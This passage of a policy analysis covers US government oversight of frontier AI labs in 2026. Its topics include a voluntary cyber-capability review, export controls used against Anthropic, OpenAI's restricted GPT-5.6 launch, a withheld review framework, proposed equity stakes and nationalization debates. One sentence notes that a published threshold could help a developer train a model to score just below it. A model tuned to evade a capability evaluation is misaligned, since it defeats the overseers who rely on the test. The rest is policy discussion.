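The review concerns hacking ability only. A model that was unusually good at biology but poor at cyberattacks would presumably fall outside it.

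Section 3(c) of the White House order rejects mandatory licensing for new models. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, secured the 30-day limit and the voluntary design, while others pushed for a mandatory one. In this case, industry's allies shaped the state's rules. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute.

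The protection in Section 3(c) is narrow because it covers only how to read that section, and Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a lab could not sue to enforce the promise that review is voluntary.

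The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the NSA's role because the agency's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation suggests that independent, government-funded research centers check the assessments while cleared agencies keep the final decision. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* views the order more favorably. It argues that a government benchmark is the groundwork any workable mandatory system would need, even though the order disclaims such a system.

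### Testing before release

Voluntary testing began earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). People at leading labs told Axios they were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures.

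These agreements alone gave officials knowledge but none of the six powers. The Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no authority to restrict a model. The Atlantic Council notes that the department had a testing agreement with Anthropic while the Pentagon was calling the company a supply chain risk.

Testing can still lead to control if another office acts on the results. Labs would then have a reason to share less. The Atlantic Council proposes that the criteria for review should not depend on what companies volunteer, and that Commerce's export office should restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI.

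### How release decisions moved

The order reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models for June 26. At the government's request, it started with a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company expected it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve each customer or only about 20 partners to get the model at launch. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. By July 8, Axios had reported that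 the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch.

No law required OpenAI to wait, and no one needed to threaten it, because it had watched the government switch off a competitor's best model two weeks before. The Center for American Progress takes this as proof that the program is voluntary in name only. OpenAI may also have thought a short preview was reasonable because the models could help hackers. It complied while objecting in public, and its own account fits both explanations.

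The evidence on whether the government chooses AI companies' customers is better than it first appeared. CNBC's July report that the administration was dictating access to new models relied on two unnamed people. A repost of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), includes a White House official's denial that the administration approves private companies' releases.

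In October the government described its AI framework records in a court case. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list, which includes 28 messages to AI labs naming the partners the government had cleared for access to a covered model before release. Officials drew the names from customer lists that the labs had submitted in confidence. The messages run from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, to September 17. The framework is dated July 31, so the government began clearing customers more than a month before it finished the rules for doing so.

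The list shows that the government regularly took part in choosing who got new models first, but not whether a lab could have ignored these messages or whether officials rejected any customer. This power was temporary for GPT-5.6, which reached the public within two weeks. It may last much longer for Mythos 5, which Anthropic agreed to confine to approved organizations.

The official actions reported in 2026 concerned releases and customers, and the export order briefly restricted what Anthropic's own foreign staff could use. There is no record of an agency stopping a training run or choosing a lab's owners.

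### The unpublished framework

The White House briefed a few large technology companies on the framework on August 4 and told them it would not publish the text. The companies agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework expressly leaves open models alone once a developer has released them. One source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers do not care about. Officials could therefore delay a leading American model while a foreign competitor released a similar one freely.

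Smaller developers complain that without seeing the framework, they cannot tell whether their next model is covered or what joining would involve. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that only the big companies have read the rules and that officials largely left out open-source developers. Customers are in a similar position. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes strong demand among companies to become trusted partners under rules that outsiders do not know.

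Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as authoritarian government, sued four federal offices on September 1 to get the framework and the legal reasoning behind it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains the group's view that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies may release products. On October 30 the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The records include the seven-page framework and a draft of the executive order from May that discusses legal authority.

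The government claimed that releasing the records could damage national security, expose confidential business information or reveal internal deliberations. No court had ruled on those claims by early November. Protect Democracy also requested the terms for joining Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the June order created to find and fix software flaws, but the government's list contains no record of such terms.

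There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. Publishing the threshold would show foreign hackers which abilities worry the NSA most, and it could help a developer train a model to score just below the line. A coalition that asked Trump in September to publish the framework accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). These reasons apply to the test questions and the exact score, but they don't obviously apply to how long a review lasts, who may become a partner or how a company can appeal.

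Facility clearances are more transparent than the framework because anyone can read the NISPOM and see what inspectors may demand. A lab that disliked its treatment under the framework would have no public rule to cite. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that even the administration did not seem to know what a developer would have to do to win approval for a model as capable as Mythos.

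### Government shares in AI companies

The government could also seek influence by owning part of a lab. On June 5 Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic stayed out of the plan. By July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that all the leading AI companies give 5 percent of their shares to US sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026, citing the *Financial Times*).

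A 5 percent holding would give officials little control. SoftBank's share of OpenAI is more than twice as large, and SoftBank still does not appoint the company's board. The terms of a stake matter more than its size, as two deals from 2025 show:

| | Intel | U.S. Steel |
|---|---|---|
| What the government got | About 10 percent of the shares | One "golden share" with almost no financial value |
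| Seat on the board | None | The president can appoint one director |
| Votes | With the board, with limited exceptions | A veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad |
| Main effect | A share of any profits | Lasting influence over management |

A golden share in an AI lab could include a veto over releases or a sale of the company. Such a veto would give officials more power than accrediting the lab's main cluster, and it would be unrelated to how well the lab guarded its weights. A 5 percent stake without a veto is closer to a tax paid in shares.

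Even a non-voting stake would create a conflict of interest. The government would profit when the lab it had invested in did well, while its officials decided whether that lab and its competitors could release new models. If the public fund held the same percentage of every leading lab, as Altman's reported version might allow, the government would have less reason to favor one over another, but it would still have a reason to favor those labs over a newcomer in which it held no stake.

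### A state-led project

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that no startup could safely handle AI much more capable than people, that private labs could not keep their secrets from China, and that a handful of executives should not control such a technology. He imagined the labs joining with cloud companies and the state in something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and moving the core researchers to a secure site. He did not expect the government to confiscate the labs.

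The government has gained some control over frontier AI. The Pentagon now runs several labs' models on classified networks, and the White House is involved in early releases. The labs remain private companies with large commercial businesses, however, and no agency directs their research. If a lab could reach SL5 through accreditation and government help, that would also answer Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that the state would need to take over the project to protect it. RAND's August 2026 design makes reaching SL5 this way plausible for running finished models, but nobody has yet shown it for training them.

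Some on the left also support public ownership, for other reasons. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control while other people's jobs and freedom are at stake. Accreditation would not answer this objection, because a secure lab would still belong to the same owners.

### Partial nationalization

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that a single state project was unlikely, because AI companies already had too much private money and too many people and customers for the government to absorb. They expected officials to take control gradually, choosing from many policy tools as threats became more serious. On this view, a company's ownership does not reliably show who controls it.

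The events of 2026 fit this account better than Aschenbrenner's. Within a few months, officials used procurement law, export controls and requests, and considered taking shares. But the account can make a shift sound more complete and deliberate than it is. Several of these steps were reactions to particular events, officials reversed one within three weeks, and a court blocked others. A government may also use several tools at once because its agencies disagree.

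### The danger of concentrated power

Other writers worry more about how a government would use the technology than about a company losing it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a small group of government or company leaders seize power, because they would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials who might refuse unlawful orders. They recommended that no single organization have sole access to the most capable systems.

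By that standard, a regime that accredited six labs and left them able to work independently would be safer than one that merged them, even if officials could see just as much of each lab's work. Classifying a model's weights would be the worst case, because the government would choose who could use the model and outsiders could not find out what it had been trained to do.

Adam Thierer opposes political control of AI more generally in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He describes calls for central management as a reaction that eventually follows every major technological revolution. His objection is weaker against rules that only prevent theft, which restrict a lab much as vault requirements restrict a bank, and applies more directly to decisions about model releases.

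### Accreditation as protection

A lab might instead want accreditation to stay independent. If officials intervene because they fear theft or misuse, they have less reason to intervene in a lab that has passed a respected test. The Falcon 9's certification helped SpaceX in a similar way.

Anthropic has taken a similar position on releases. After the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). A large lab can comply with such a process more easily than a small one, so the company's interest and the public's may not match exactly.

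To protect companies, the Atlantic Council's proposals would require officials to publish the criteria for restricting a model and give the company notice and a way to appeal. For an emergency order, officials would have to send the relevant committees of Congress a written finding of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless they produced new evidence. Under those rules, the government might still have suspended Fable 5, but Anthropic could have contested the finding instead of negotiating in private.

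Anthropic had already passed the government's most demanding test for companies when the Pentagon excluded it. A certificate protects a lab only against officials who use the certification process. To strengthen that protection, Congress would also have to limit the other ways officials can restrict a lab, including export controls and supply chain designations, or at least require officials to explain why an accredited lab's safeguards were not enough. The Atlantic Council concedes that a statute cannot stop a future administration from acting differently, though it would give judges a clear standard to enforce.
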